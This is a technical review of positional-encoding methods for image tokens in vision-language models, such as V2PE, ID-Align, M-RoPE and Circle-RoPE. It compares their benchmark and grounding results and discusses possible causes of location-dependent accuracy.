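Ge and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, first on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and then on inputs of up to 256,000. They tested the first version on Long-VQA, which lengthens the inputs of ordinary benchmark questions by adding images from other questions. They tested both versions on an image-retrieval task, in which the model has to find a target image in a long mixture of pictures and text. The table shows the first version's Long-VQA scores and the second version's retrieval scores.

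| Step | Long-VQA, 16,000 tokens | Long-VQA, 64,000 tokens | Retrieval, 256,000 tokens | Retrieval, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.3 | 25.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 63.4 | 39.7 | 75.2 | 2.5 |
| 1/16 | 62.9 | 42.5 | 96.2 | 45.1 |
| 1/64 | 61.0 | 42.2 | 94.1 | 62.8 |
| 1/256 | 58.2 | 40.3 | 95.7 | 64.5 |

Small steps help a lot on the longest inputs. Ge and colleagues think this is because the indices stay within the range used in training. The Long-VQA results fit this explanation better than one based on distance to the text. At 16,000 tokens, reducing the step from 1 to 1/4 gains only 1.1 points, and a step of 1/256 loses 4.1. If bringing images closer to the text were useful in itself, the smallest steps should have helped at this length too.

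The retrieval results are less clear. At 16,000 tokens, half the length of its training inputs, the first version scores 61.2 with a step of 1 and 84.2 with a step of 1/4. But its training indices probably covered a much smaller range than the number of tokens. If all nine steps were equally likely, the average step was about 0.22, so 32,000 image tokens would usually have spanned only about 7,000 positions. A 16,000-token test with a step of 1 would then have gone beyond the usual training range.

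Ge and colleagues also trained models with a single fixed step, which avoids this problem. With a step of 1, performance declined beyond 8,000 tokens, while models with steps of 1/16 and 1/256 stayed stable. Shorter distances may help somewhat, or the step-1 model may have needed more training on large indices.

V2PE compresses the position indices but keeps every image token, and its retrieval stayed stable at all the step sizes Ge and colleagues compared. They also tried pooling, which averages image tokens together to leave fewer of them, and retrieval got much worse with fewer than 16 tokens.

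All these scores are averages over questions. The retrieval task tests whether a model can find an image in a long input, not whether it is as accurate at the top of that image as at the bottom.

### Results on ordinary images

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, used V2PE from the multimodal pre-training stage onwards. They report results for the pre-trained 8-billion-parameter model at five step sizes, and for a version without V2PE. The table shows these results beside those of the 2-billion-parameter model that Ge and colleagues fine-tuned. DocVQA and InfographicVQA contain questions about documents and infographics. The two averages cover different sets of benchmarks.

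| Step | 2B: DocVQA | 2B: InfographicVQA | 2B: POPE | 2B: average | 8B: DocVQA | 8B: InfographicVQA | 8B: POPE | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without V2PE | 85.7 | 57.1 | 88.9 | 72.2 | 89.4 | 69.4 | 87.9 | 75.2 |
| 1 | 84.9 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 72.7 | 90.2 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 75.7 |
| 1/4 | 84.7 | 56.5 | 88.2 | 72.8 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| 1/16 | 84.3 | 55.2 | 88.1 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 70.4 | 88.2 | 75.6 |
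| 1/64 | 83.0 | 53.6 | 88.0 | 72.0 | 89.4 | 69.6 | 88.3 | 75.3 |
| 1/256 | 81.6 | 51.7 | 88.0 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 88.3 | 75.0 |

(The 2-billion-parameter model without V2PE trained only on short inputs, so it differs from the others in its data as well.)

At the smallest steps, both models get worse at reading documents and infographics. When the step shrinks from 1/4 to 1/256, the smaller model loses 3.1 points on DocVQA and 4.8 on InfographicVQA, and the larger one loses 2.5 and 4.0. Ge and colleagues suggest that InternVL2 had already adapted to ordinary indices before they fine-tuned it. But InternVL3, which had V2PE throughout its multimodal pre-training, loses nearly as much. More likely, pages full of small text require a model to tell many neighbouring patches apart, and at 1/256 their indices are almost identical. Scores on POPE, a test of object hallucination, change by less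 than half a point, so that test would not have revealed this loss.

Small steps also account for less than half of the gain from V2PE in InternVL3. The V2PE model has its best average at a step of 1/4, where it scores 0.7 points higher than the version without V2PE. At a step of 1, where its indices are the ordinary ones, it still scores 0.5 points higher. Training with varied steps may have made the model more robust, or the difference may be chance variation between the two training runs.

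All other published results for InternVL3 use a step of 1. Its 78-billion-parameter version averages 91.4 percent on the RefCOCO datasets, but this score measures box accuracy only with ordinary numbering. Ge and colleagues report no box accuracy for their own model.

### Indices inherited from a thumbnail

Many models process a large image twice, once as a thumbnail for an overview and once as high-resolution tiles for detail. LLaVA-NeXT puts the thumbnail's tokens before the tiles' tokens. For a 672 by 672 pixel image, it uses 576 tokens for the thumbnail and 2,304 for the tiles, not counting separators.

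Li and Zhang (2025), in *ID-Align*, object that this numbering puts matching parts of the two versions far apart. Consider a thumbnail of 2 by 2 tokens with indices 1 to 4, followed by a high-resolution grid of 4 by 4 tokens with indices 5 to 20. The top-left high-resolution token, at 5, is only 1 step from the bottom-right thumbnail token, but 4 steps from the top-left one, which shows the same part of the image. ID-Align gives each high-resolution token the index of its matching thumbnail token:

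```
Thumbnail     High resolution
1 2           1 1 2 2
3 4           1 1 2 2
              3 3 4 4
              3 3 4 4
```

The first text token now has index 5 instead of 21. For the 672-pixel image, the furthest token is 576 steps from the text instead of 2,880, the same distance as in LLaVA-1.5. The top of the image is still the furthest part. ID-Align removes the extra distance that high resolution adds but doesn't make the distances to different parts of the thumbnail more even.

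The matching also depends on the interpolation method. Li and Zhang describe resizing the thumbnail's table of indices to the high-resolution grid by interpolation and rounding the results to whole numbers. Copying the nearest value would produce the grid above, but linear interpolation would produce a different one. A quarter of the way between two 24-token rows, the interpolated value is 6 higher than the value in the upper row, which is the index of a patch six columns to the right.

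Li and Zhang's case for the method depends on long-term decay, the tendency of attention scores to fall as queries and keys get further apart. They examined this tendency more carefully than most. They showed that when queries and keys are normally distributed, the average score can rise or fall with distance, depending on their means. They then took real queries and keys from Vicuna, moved them further apart, and found that the average score fell. However, those queries and keys came from Wikipedia text, and image tokens may behave differently.

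The tests of ID-Align compare LLaVA-NeXT models trained with and without it, using the same data and settings. All tests use greedy decoding. One pair combines Vicuna-7B with a CLIP encoder, and the other combines Qwen2.5-7B with SigLIP.

| Benchmark | Vicuna, ordinary | Vicuna, ID-Align | Change | Change with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 66.58 | 68.21 | +1.63 | +0.34 |
| MMStar | 36.61 | 38.32 | +1.71 | −0.39 |
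| RealWorldQA | 58.43 | 59.18 | +0.75 | −0.39 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps and web pages) | 51.38 | 51.56 | +0.18 | +1.06 |
| POPE, accuracy | 87.97 | 88.66 | +0.69 | −0.01 |
| MME | 65.22 | 65.50 | +0.28 | +1.11 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 65.74 | 66.39 | +0.65 | +0.29 |
| VQAv2 | 79.75 | 80.02 | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| ScienceQA | 69.41 | 70.70 | +1.29 | +0.45 |

The average rises by 0.82 points with Vicuna and 0.31 with Qwen2.5. The comparisons are credible, but the gains are small and each model had only one training run. Li and Zhang attribute the smaller gain with Qwen2.5 to its slower RoPE rotations, which make it less sensitive to changes in the indices. The Qwen2.5 model also has a different encoder and a higher baseline, so this explanation remains untested.

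The abstract highlights a gain of 6.09 points on relation reasoning, a part of MMBench that covers social, natural and physical relations. Spatial relationships are in a separate category, which gained 1.40 points. The relation-reasoning scores are consistent with a set of 115 questions, so the gain would be seven more correct answers. The same model's logical reasoning score fell by 1.69 points.

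Li and Zhang also compared ID-Align with V2PE at a step of 1/2 and with M-RoPE, using a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters. ID-Align scored highest on MMBench (57.68) and MMStar (39.74), but V2PE or M-RoPE did better on some other tests, including POPE and AI2D. The comparison did not include a model with ordinary indices, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods helps at that size. Li and Zhang did not test box accuracy or accuracy by location.

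### Turning neighbouring patches further apart

V2PE assumes that neighbouring patches can share almost the same index. By contrast, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reading Images Like Texts* that RoPE makes positions in an image too hard to tell apart. They studied the Qwen2-VL models, whose vision encoders use RoPE with separate row and column indices, and changed the rotations in those encoders rather than in the language model.

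Their argument concerns the slowest pairs of entries. Whether one object lies to the left or right of another changes the sign of a sine term in the attention score. For the slowest pair, the sines for 50 patches to the left and 50 to the right differ by only about 0.01, so other parts of the score can easily drown out the difference. Their method, RoPE scaling, speeds up the slow pairs. It multiplies the speed of pair i in a vector with d entries by

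g(i) = 1 + α(2i/d)ᵖ

The values chosen for Qwen2-VL-2B were α = 99 and p = 8. With these values, a pair halfway along the vector turns 1.4 times as fast as before, one nine-tenths of the way along turns 44 times as fast, and the slowest turns 100 times as fast. The difference between the two sines rises from 0.01 to about 0.96.

The method can work without training, but Li and colleagues chose the best α and p separately for each benchmark, which inflates the training-free results. The fairer comparison is between models they fine-tuned on the same 60,000 spatial questions, with and without scaling, although they searched for good settings there too.

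| Benchmark of spatial relations | Change at 2B | Change at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| What's Up A | +0.88 | +0.05 |
| What's Up B | +1.96 | +0.44 |
| VSR | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| COCO-spatial 1 | +0.95 | +0.62 |
| COCO-spatial 2 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
| GQA-spatial 1 | +0.95 | +0.26 |
| GQA-spatial 2 | +0.28 | −0.92 |

Scaling adds 0.7 points on average to the smaller model and 0.2 to the larger one. Fine-tuning alone often adds more. On COCO-spatial 1, it raises the smaller model's score by 8.2 points before any scaling. General ability seems unaffected, since the larger model scores 85.56 on MMBench with scaling and 85.45 without. The spatial benchmarks test how objects are arranged relative to one another. Li and colleagues do not report box accuracy or accuracy by location.

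### Nearness against distinguishability

One approach changes the language model and the other changes the vision encoder, so they do not directly conflict. A model could keep patches well apart in the encoder and then place them close together in the language model. Within the language model, however, there is a trade-off.

Suppose patch a has index 10, patch b has index 30, and the text starts at 40. The patches are 30 and 10 steps from the text, a difference of 20, which is also the distance between them. So making their distances to the text more equal always brings the patches closer to each other. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* proves that in the limiting case, with one or several indices per token, RoPE treats all patches alike relative to the text only if it applies no rotation between any two patches. The solution is to give each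 patch two sets of positions, one for attention from text to image and another for attention among image tokens. In experiments with this design, positions among the image tokens helped with fine-grained grounding, while differences in the patches' positions relative to the text added little and sometimes hurt.

Blurring position indices does less harm when the encoder has already put position information into the image tokens. Li and colleagues overwrote the tokens of one object in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with those of another object in the same picture. The model's average probability for the correct spatial relation fell only from 0.909 to 0.858, so the remaining object's tokens apparently contained most of the information needed to answer. Much less position information seems to survive LLaVA's encoder. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier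 to predict each token's exact position. It was right 98 percent of the time in the encoder's first layer, but only 2.6 percent of the time in the layer that feeds the language model. Random guessing among 576 positions would be right 0.2 percent of the time, and the test counts a miss by one patch as an error, so some approximate position information may remain.

Chien and colleagues also show that disturbing the indices can greatly reduce box accuracy. When they removed 1 percent of the image tokens in MiniGPTv2, another vision-language model, box accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 87.35 to 18.58 percent, while question-answering accuracy on GQA fell only from 59.6 to 58.77 percent. The missing tokens can't explain such a large drop in box accuracy. The pruning method also sorts the remaining tokens by importance before the model numbers them, which scrambles the image. In LLaVA, restoring the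 original indices after heavier pruning raised RefCOCO accuracy from 15.34 to 51.42 percent, close to the unpruned model's 56.14 percent. *Nüwa* (2026) likewise attributes lower grounding accuracy after pruning to the loss of global positions.

V2PE and ID-Align are much less disruptive than this because they keep the patches roughly in order and train the model on the new indices, so the pruning results don't imply that they will ruin grounding. But a method can destroy box accuracy while leaving question answering almost intact, which makes the averages reported for V2PE and ID-Align poor evidence that they preserve grounding.

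V2PE would make it fairly easy to test directly whether the distance between image tokens causes the location gap, because a model trained with it can run at nine step sizes without retraining. Researchers could run the pasted-object test on the same model at each step size, with absent objects included, and also measure box accuracy on RefCOCO. Reducing the step from 1 to 1/256 shrinks the distances by a factor of 256 but leaves the token order, the mask and the model's weights unchanged. If distance causes the gap, the gap should narrow as the step gets smaller, and the RefCOCO scores would show whether the boxes become less accurate.

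## Two-dimensional indices and Circle-RoPE

A single index per token can't match the two-dimensional layout of an image. Multimodal RoPE, or M-RoPE, gives each token separate indices for time, height and width. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Qwen2-VL*, and later Qwen models use versions of it. Circle-RoPE bends the grid of image positions into a circle so that every patch is equally far from the text but still has its own position.

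### M-RoPE on a small grid

A text token has the same number for all three indices, so M-RoPE treats plain text as ordinary RoPE does. The tokens of an image share one time index, and their height and width indices give their row and column. In a video, the time index rises by one with each frame. Text after an image starts at one more than the largest index so far.

For example, suppose two text tokens, with indices 0 and 1, come before an image of 3 by 3 tokens. Every image token then has time index 2, and the height and width indices are:

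```
(2,2) (2,3) (2,4)
(3,2) (3,3) (3,4)
(4,2) (4,3) (4,4)
```

The next text token has index 5 on all three axes. It is three steps from the top-left image token on every axis. It is also three steps from the bottom-right token in time, but only one step in height and one in width.

On a 24 by 24 grid, no image token is more than 24 steps from the first text token on any axis, compared with up to 576 steps in raster order. Patches that share an edge are one step apart on one axis. The bottom-right corner is still closest to the text, and the token order and causal mask do not change.

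### Why Qwen3-VL reassigned the frequencies

Each axis controls only some of the rotating pairs in a query or key. According to *GIRAFFE* (2024), M-RoPE divides the pairs among time, height and width in a ratio of 2:3:3. With 64 pairs, time gets the 16 fastest, height the next 24 and width the 24 slowest. The table shows the rotation speeds for a RoPE base of 1,000,000, which *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* uses in its experiments.

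| Axis | Pairs | Fastest rotation per step | Slowest rotation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 | 57° | 2.2° |
| Height | 24 | 1.8° | 0.013° |
| Width | 24 | 0.010° | 0.00007° |

Moving from the top row of a 24 by 24 grid to the bottom row turns the fastest height pair by 42 degrees, while moving from the left edge to the right edge turns the fastest width pair by less than a quarter of a degree. The width index therefore has almost no effect on attention within an image of this size. This may be one reason the Qwen2.5-VL models that Cui and colleagues tested relied on the vision encoder to tell left from right.

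The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a different reason for changing the scheme: the uneven frequencies hurt the understanding of long videos. Time has only fast pairs in that scheme, so attention between distant frames falls quickly. Qwen3-VL instead assigns the pairs to the axes in turn, so each axis gets fast, medium and slow ones. If the first pair goes to time, the second to height and the third to width, the fastest height pair turns by 46 degrees per row and the fastest width pair by 37 degrees per column.

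Interleaving the frequencies doesn't make the distances to the text more equal. It may make horizontal position matter more, because the width index now has a real effect. On the nine-cell probe, accuracy varied more between cells for Qwen3-VL-8B than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (variance 5.98 versus 1.54), although the two models differ in many other ways.

### Comparisons under the same training

In *Qwen2-VL*, Wang, Bai and colleagues compared M-RoPE with ordinary RoPE in a small model. M-RoPE scored an average of 0.8 points higher on eight image benchmarks and 1.8 points higher on three video benchmarks. Most of the gain on images came from MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, where the score rose from 39.2 to 43.4. The average gain on the other seven image benchmarks was 0.3 points. The comparison did not include grounding.

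Huang, Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding*. They combined the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model and trained one model per numbering on the same 2 million examples, keeping the encoder frozen. VideoRoPE and HoPE are video methods that assign the slowest pairs to time and centre each image on the line of text indices. (This HoPE is unrelated to the 2024 paper on decay.) The multi-head version gives each axis its own attention heads. The image column is the plain average of scores on ten benchmarks, and the last column is the average grounding accuracy over the eight RefCOCO splits.

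| Numbering | Ten image benchmarks | ChartQA | DocVQA | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE, raster order | 64.8 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 73.5 |
| M-RoPE | 64.3 | 63.6 | 81.5 | 73.7 |
| VideoRoPE | 59.1 | 54.9 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| HoPE | 59.3 | 55.4 | 60.1 | 73.3 |
| Circle-RoPE | 62.1 | 53.7 | 77.7 | 75.0 |
| Multi-head, with reset | 64.9 | 62.4 | 81.3 | 74.9 |
| Interleaved, with reset | 65.8 | 62.1 | 83.7 | 75.8 |

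M-RoPE's grounding score is only 0.2 points above that of raster order, so two-dimensional indices alone do little for grounding here. The interleaved version scores 2.2 points higher than M-RoPE, but it also includes what Huang and colleagues call spatial reset. Ordinary M-RoPE continues an image's height and width indices from the text before it, while spatial reset starts them from 0 for every image. Interleaving without the reset scores 74.4, so about a third of the gain comes from interleaving and two thirds from the reset. This split is only approximate, because the differences are small and come from single training runs. The Qwen3-VL report's description of interleaving doesn't mention a reset.

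Huang and colleagues introduced the reset because M-RoPE models concentrated attention on the top-left corner of each image or video frame. Long-term decay should have the opposite effect, since that corner is the furthest from the text that follows. They compare this concentration to the strong attention that language models give to the first tokens of a text, and argue that small indices for image tokens suit this pattern. On document images, the reset raised the share of attention that went to image tokens in layer 28 from 11.7 to 23.2 percent, but slightly lowered it in layer 12. More attention to the image doesn't show that accuracy became more even across it.

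Other changes to the layout severely impaired the models' output. With VideoRoPE's centred layout, indices of image tokens can overlap with those of the answer, and some models produced endless repetitions such as "1111". Huang and colleagues also widened the gap between image and text indices to match raster order. The DocVQA score fell to 70.4, and the model produced fluent answers that were not based on the image. The text's distance from the image as a whole therefore seems to matter, whether or not distance explains differences in accuracy between regions of the image.

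### Grounding on screenshots

Screenshots are a demanding test of position indices because a model may have to return the exact pixel coordinates of a small button. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, independently developed almost the same interleaving as Qwen3-VL. They argue that M-RoPE's unequal frequencies make it harder to locate targets equally well on both axes. They alternate the pairs between height and width only, since a screenshot has no time axis.

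They tested it by training models from scratch on 775,000 screenshots, with a SigLIP encoder and a Qwen2.5 language model. But their approach also adds RULER tokens. Each RULER token contains a pixel coordinate as text and has the same position index as the patches at that coordinate. The model can find the nearest RULER token and add a small correction, instead of working out the full coordinate from the image.

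Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B with these extra tokens, while keeping its original M-RoPE, raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 31.1 to 37.2 percent. Some of that gain may come from the additional training on screenshots, but either way, the model improved without any renumbering of its image tokens.

### From a grid to a circle

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Circle-RoPE*, start from the objection that M-RoPE still places some patches closer to the text than others. Text indices lie on a diagonal line through the space of time, height and width, at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and so on. Circle-RoPE places the image tokens on a circle around this line, in three steps:

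1. Subtract the midpoint of the grid from every patch's coordinates, so that the image is centred on zero.
2. Move every patch onto a flat circle. Its angle is a weighted average of two angles, and the radius is the same for all patches.
3. Rotate the circle in three dimensions until the line of text indices passes through its centre at a right angle.

A text token and the circle then form a cone, with the text token at the tip. If the text token is m steps from the centre on each axis and the circle has radius R, the text token's distance to every patch is √(3m² + R²).

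The first of the two angles in step 2 is the patch's direction from the centre of the image, stretched so that the patches cover the full circle. Used alone, it would put all patches on the same ray from the centre in the same place. The second angle spaces the patches evenly in raster order. With equal weights, the nine patches of a 3 by 3 grid get these angles, in degrees:

```
  0   46   91
240  157  177
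274  269  263
```

All nine are different, but the circle distorts the layout. The top corners are 91 degrees apart, while the bottom corners are only 11 degrees apart. The top-left patch is 120 degrees from the patch directly below it. At the recommended radius of 10, the circumference is about 63 steps. A 24 by 24 grid puts 576 patches on that circle, so neighbours on it are about 0.1 steps apart on average.

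Wang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the circle weakens the model's representation of rows and columns. Their solution, Alternating Geometry Encoding, alternates between Circle-RoPE and M-RoPE from one layer to the next. The circle is meant to help the model match words to image regions without favouring certain positions, and the grid is meant to help it combine details from neighbouring patches. Only half the layers in the recommended model therefore place all patches equally far from the text.

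### Per-Token Distance

To measure how unequal the distances are, the Circle-RoPE paper defines Per-Token Distance, or PTD. For each text token, one takes its distance to every image token and calculates how far these distances lie from their own mean, on average. PTD is the average of the results over all text tokens:

PTD = Σₜ Σᵢ |d(t, i) − d̄ₜ| / (number of text tokens × number of image tokens)

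where d(t, i) is the straight-line distance between text token t and image token i, and d̄ₜ is the mean distance from text token t to the image.

If nine image tokens in raster order precede five text tokens, the image tokens are 1 to 9 steps from the first text token, with a mean of 5. The absolute deviations from the mean are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 20/9, or 2.22. For later text tokens, all nine distances grow by the same amount, so the deviations stay the same and PTD is 2.22.

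On a 3 by 3 grid with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 2, the distance from a faraway text token to the patch in row r and column c is roughly a constant minus (r + c)/√2. The nine values of r + c have a mean of 2 and an average deviation of 8/9, which gives a PTD of about 0.63. The published figure of 0.64 matches text that starts at index 9. Under M-RoPE's own rule the text would start at 3, and the result would be 0.66. (The calculation leaves out the time axis.)

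One shared index for the whole image gives a PTD of 0 because all nine distances are equal. Circle-RoPE also gives a PTD of 0, but it keeps the nine positions distinct.

### Equal distances, unequal scores

The argument for Circle-RoPE depends on the claim that a PTD of 0 removes the preference for certain positions. But two patches equally far from a text token can still get different rotations, because RoPE doesn't compute straight-line distance. It rotates some pairs of dimensions by the difference in time, others by the difference in height and the rest by the difference in width, and each pair has its own speed.

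Consider patches A and B, with time, height and width indices (7, −7, 0) and (0, −7, 7). Both lie on a circle of radius 9.9 around the line of text indices. A text token at (10, 10, 10) differs from A by (3, 17, 10) and from B by (10, 17, 3), so both are 19.95 steps away. Suppose that each axis has one pair, turning by 30, 3 and 0.3 degrees per step for time, height and width, and that the patches have identical content that matches the query perfectly. The scores are then

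A: cos 90° + cos 51° + cos 3° ≈ 0 + 0.63 + 1.00 = 1.63

B: cos 300° + cos 51° + cos 0.9° ≈ 0.50 + 0.63 + 1.00 = 2.13

Patch B gets a score about 30 percent higher, purely because of where it lies on the circle.

The formal proof in the appendix of the Circle-RoPE paper depends on several assumptions. The first is that, when content matches, queries and keys are aligned in each pair with no preferred direction of rotation. This removes the sine terms from the expected score and leaves a weighted sum of cosines, as in the example. It is a strong simplification, because attention cannot tell left from right without the sine terms.

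The proof then replaces the three differences in time, height and width with the length of the offset, on the grounds that the sum of cosines typically falls as that length grows. But this tendency doesn't mean that all offsets of the same length give the same sum, so the replacement assumes what needs to be proved. Patches A and B, for example, satisfy the first assumption and are equally far away, yet their scores differ.

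The theorem also assumes that the score falls with distance at a rate that stays between two positive limits. This may not hold either, because RoPE scores can rise again at larger distances. Under all these assumptions, the theorem bounds the position preference above and below by multiples of PTD, so a PTD of 0 implies no preference. That conclusion doesn't follow unless offsets are replaced with lengths.

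*Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* gives the correct condition. Two patches get the same rotation relative to a text token only if, in every pair of dimensions, the difference between their coordinates on that pair's axis produces a whole number of full turns. Because each axis has many rotation speeds, distinct patches on the circle will not meet this condition. The same paper's proof about shared layouts, discussed with V2PE, shows that no other shape could solve the problem as long as text and image tokens use the same set of positions.

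PTD can still describe how distances vary within a layout, but a PTD of 0 doesn't mean that attention is free of position effects. Circle-RoPE replaces one pattern of preferences with another, and the new pattern depends on which axes get the fast pairs.

### What Circle-RoPE gains and loses

Circle-RoPE could still be useful despite the faulty proof. Wang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1 million examples, once with M-RoPE and once with the alternating version of Circle-RoPE.

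| Benchmark | M-RoPE, fine-tuned | Circle-RoPE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 51.56 | 52.11 | +0.55 |
| MMMU-Pro | 28.01 | 28.44 | +0.43 |
| MathVista | 62.40 | 63.40 | +1.00 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 79.22 | 81.80 | +2.58 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.10 | 66.54 | +0.44 |
| Average | 57.46 | 58.46 | +1.00 |

All five scores rise, but AI2D accounts for more than half of the total gain. The increase on MMMU is equivalent to five more correct answers out of 900. On LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters, the average score across three benchmarks is 26.95 with ordinary RoPE, 26.93 with M-RoPE and 27.36 with Circle-RoPE.

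The ablations do little to support the design. The average score is 58.33 with the circle in every layer, 58.42 with it only in the upper half, 58.44 with it only in the lower half, and 58.46 with it in alternate layers. These averages differ by at most 0.13 points, which is no reason to prefer alternation. Scores on individual benchmarks vary more, and alternation scores highest on AI2D but lowest on MathVista.

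Mixing the two angles matters just as little. With the radius fixed at 10, equal weights give an average of 47.98 on three benchmarks, and using only the direction from the centre gives 47.97, even though many patches then have identical positions. So keeping patches distinct hardly improves scores on these benchmarks. An automatic radius with equal weights lowers the average to 46.29, below the fine-tuned M-RoPE model's 47.32. The *Circle-RoPE* ablation omits that score and uses the model before fine-tuning as its "baseline", which makes each variant's gain look larger or its loss smaller.

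Another table compares Circle-RoPE with a single shared index, to show that equal distances are not enough and the model also needs to tell patches apart. The shared index averages 54.67, M-RoPE 56.76 and Circle-RoPE 57.76. These results are hard to trust because the M-RoPE and Circle-RoPE scores are lower than in the main results by exactly the same amounts on the five benchmarks (1.00, 0.50, 1.00, 1.00 and 0 points). Two separately trained models would not normally shift by identical amounts, and the paper doesn't explain why they did. The comparison also puts the shared index at a disadvantage, because fine-tuning starts from a model that learned M-RoPE.

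The new positions also led to a higher loss during training. After 3,000 steps, Circle-RoPE's loss was 0.808, against 0.800 for M-RoPE, and its score on MathVision, another mathematics benchmark, was slightly lower. After 8,463 steps, its MathVision score was 0.39 points higher, but its loss was still worse, at 0.773 against 0.767.

To measure grounding, Wang, Guo and colleagues used TAM, a benchmark that scores how well a model's response to each word overlaps with the relevant part of the image. The score for objects rose only from 26.15 to 26.23, while the score for suppressing irrelevant regions rose from 71.19 to 74.64.

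The comparison by Huang and colleagues is more favourable to Circle-RoPE on grounding and less favourable on everything else. Their Circle-RoPE model beats both M-RoPE and raster order on all eight RefCOCO splits, by an average of 1.3 points over M-RoPE and 1.5 over raster order. But it scores lower than M-RoPE by 9.8 points on ChartQA, 3.8 on DocVQA, 3.0 on MMMU and 0.5 on AI2D, the source of most of the gain in the original paper. Huang and colleagues suspect that the circle puts too much distance between image and text. Their description doesn't mention alternating layers, which might have reduced the losses on charts and documents.

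Neither group measured accuracy by location, so it is unknown whether Circle-RoPE narrows the location gap.

### Separate positions for text and image

Zhaoyi Liu and colleagues, in the *Disentangling* paper, used their two sets of positions per patch to test what Circle-RoPE is meant to achieve. Attention between text and image and attention among image tokens can each use either the normal grid positions or one position shared by all patches, which gives four versions of the model.

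They first applied the four versions to the official Qwen3-VL models without retraining. They then trained new models with the same architecture and interleaved M-RoPE, three times for each version. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on the RefCOCO datasets, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 and a strict one of 0.9.

| Grid positions used for | Official 2B, 0.5 | Official 4B, 0.5 | Trained 2B, 0.5 | Trained 2B, 0.9 | Trained 4B, 0.5 | Trained 4B, 0.9 |
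|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text–image and image–image attention | 82.4 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 19.3 | 86.4 | 28.0 |
| Image–image attention only | 82.5 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 20.5 | 86.5 | 29.2 |
| Text–image attention only | 18.5 | 16.3 | 82.2 | 18.6 | 85.9 | 23.9 |
| Neither (one shared position) | 18.7 | 16.4 | 82.8 | 18.9 | 86.2 | 26.2 |

In the official models, removing the differences in patches' grid positions relative to text changes box accuracy by only 0.1 points. Grounding does, however, depend on the positions of image tokens relative to each other. Without them, the official 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy falls from 86.1 to 5.3 percent.

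The models trained from the start without any grid positions in the language model lose at most 0.2 points at the usual threshold, presumably because they learn to use the position information from the vision encoder. This is the best evidence so far that a shared index is compatible with accurate grounding, as CogVLM's scores had suggested. At the strict threshold, however, the 4-billion-parameter model loses 1.8 points. The official models fail because they learned to depend on the grid positions that the experiment removed.

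Treating all patches alike relative to the text, while preserving their grid layout, gives the highest box accuracy in both trained models. Both models gain 1.2 points at the strict threshold, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points between runs. Their average scores on four spatial benchmarks rise by 1.2 and 1.3 points, and their general visual scores barely change. With other layouts, the gain at the strict threshold ranges from 1.4 points for VideoRoPE to 9.1 for HoPE, though Zhaoyi Liu and colleagues trained those models only once.

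These gains suggest that Circle-RoPE's aim is sound, even though its circle doesn't achieve it. But they are modest under interleaved M-RoPE, and may not carry over to the much larger training runs of commercial models. Using two sets of positions also requires a custom attention computation, whereas Circle-RoPE only changes the indices.

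## Whether distance, masking or training causes the unevenness

Most of the remedies assume that distance from the text causes the location gap, but two other explanations are at least as plausible. The causal mask treats early and late patches differently, and training may bias a model toward finding objects in some places more than in others. The cause matters because renumbering the tokens would not fix a problem that comes from the training data.

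### Three explanations and their predictions

If distance is the cause, RoPE weakens attention to patches whose indices are far from those of the text, so in raster order the model is less accurate at the top of the image. If the mask is the cause, accuracy may be lower there because a patch in the top row can attend only to the few patches before it and so carries little information about the rest of the scene. Reversing the tokens moved the accuracy gap, but it changed distance and masking together, so it can't separate these explanations.

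The unevenness may also come from the training data, which reflects how people take and describe pictures. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, and lamps usually appear near the top of a picture and shoes near the bottom. A model trained on such pictures may learn less about objects in unusual places. It may also get used to prompt conventions, such as the image always coming before the question.

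| Explanation | Only the indices change | Only the mask changes | Only the training data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The gap follows the new distances, and a shared index removes it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Mask | Little effect | The gap follows the new mask | Little effect |
| Training | Little effect | Little effect | The gap follows where objects appear in the new data |

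These predictions apply to models that train with the change. Altering a finished model also disrupts whatever it learned about the old arrangement.

The causes can also combine. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the mask and the position encoding are the only parts of a transformer whose output depends on token order. Training can therefore make the language model favor part of the sequence only through them. If every patch had the same index and could attend to every other patch, any remaining gap in accuracy would have to come from the vision encoder's output and how the language model had learned to use it.

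### Accuracy does not follow distance

In the nine-cell probe, the two LLaVA models were most accurate in the top row, which is furthest from the text. The February 2026 revision by Zhu and colleagues adds other models with the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B averages 74.9 percent in the top row, 72.0 in the middle and 70.5 in the bottom. Gemma3n-E4B, a small model from the Gemma 3 family, falls from 90.3 percent in the top row to 87.8 in the bottom. InternVL3-8B is almost equally accurate across rows.

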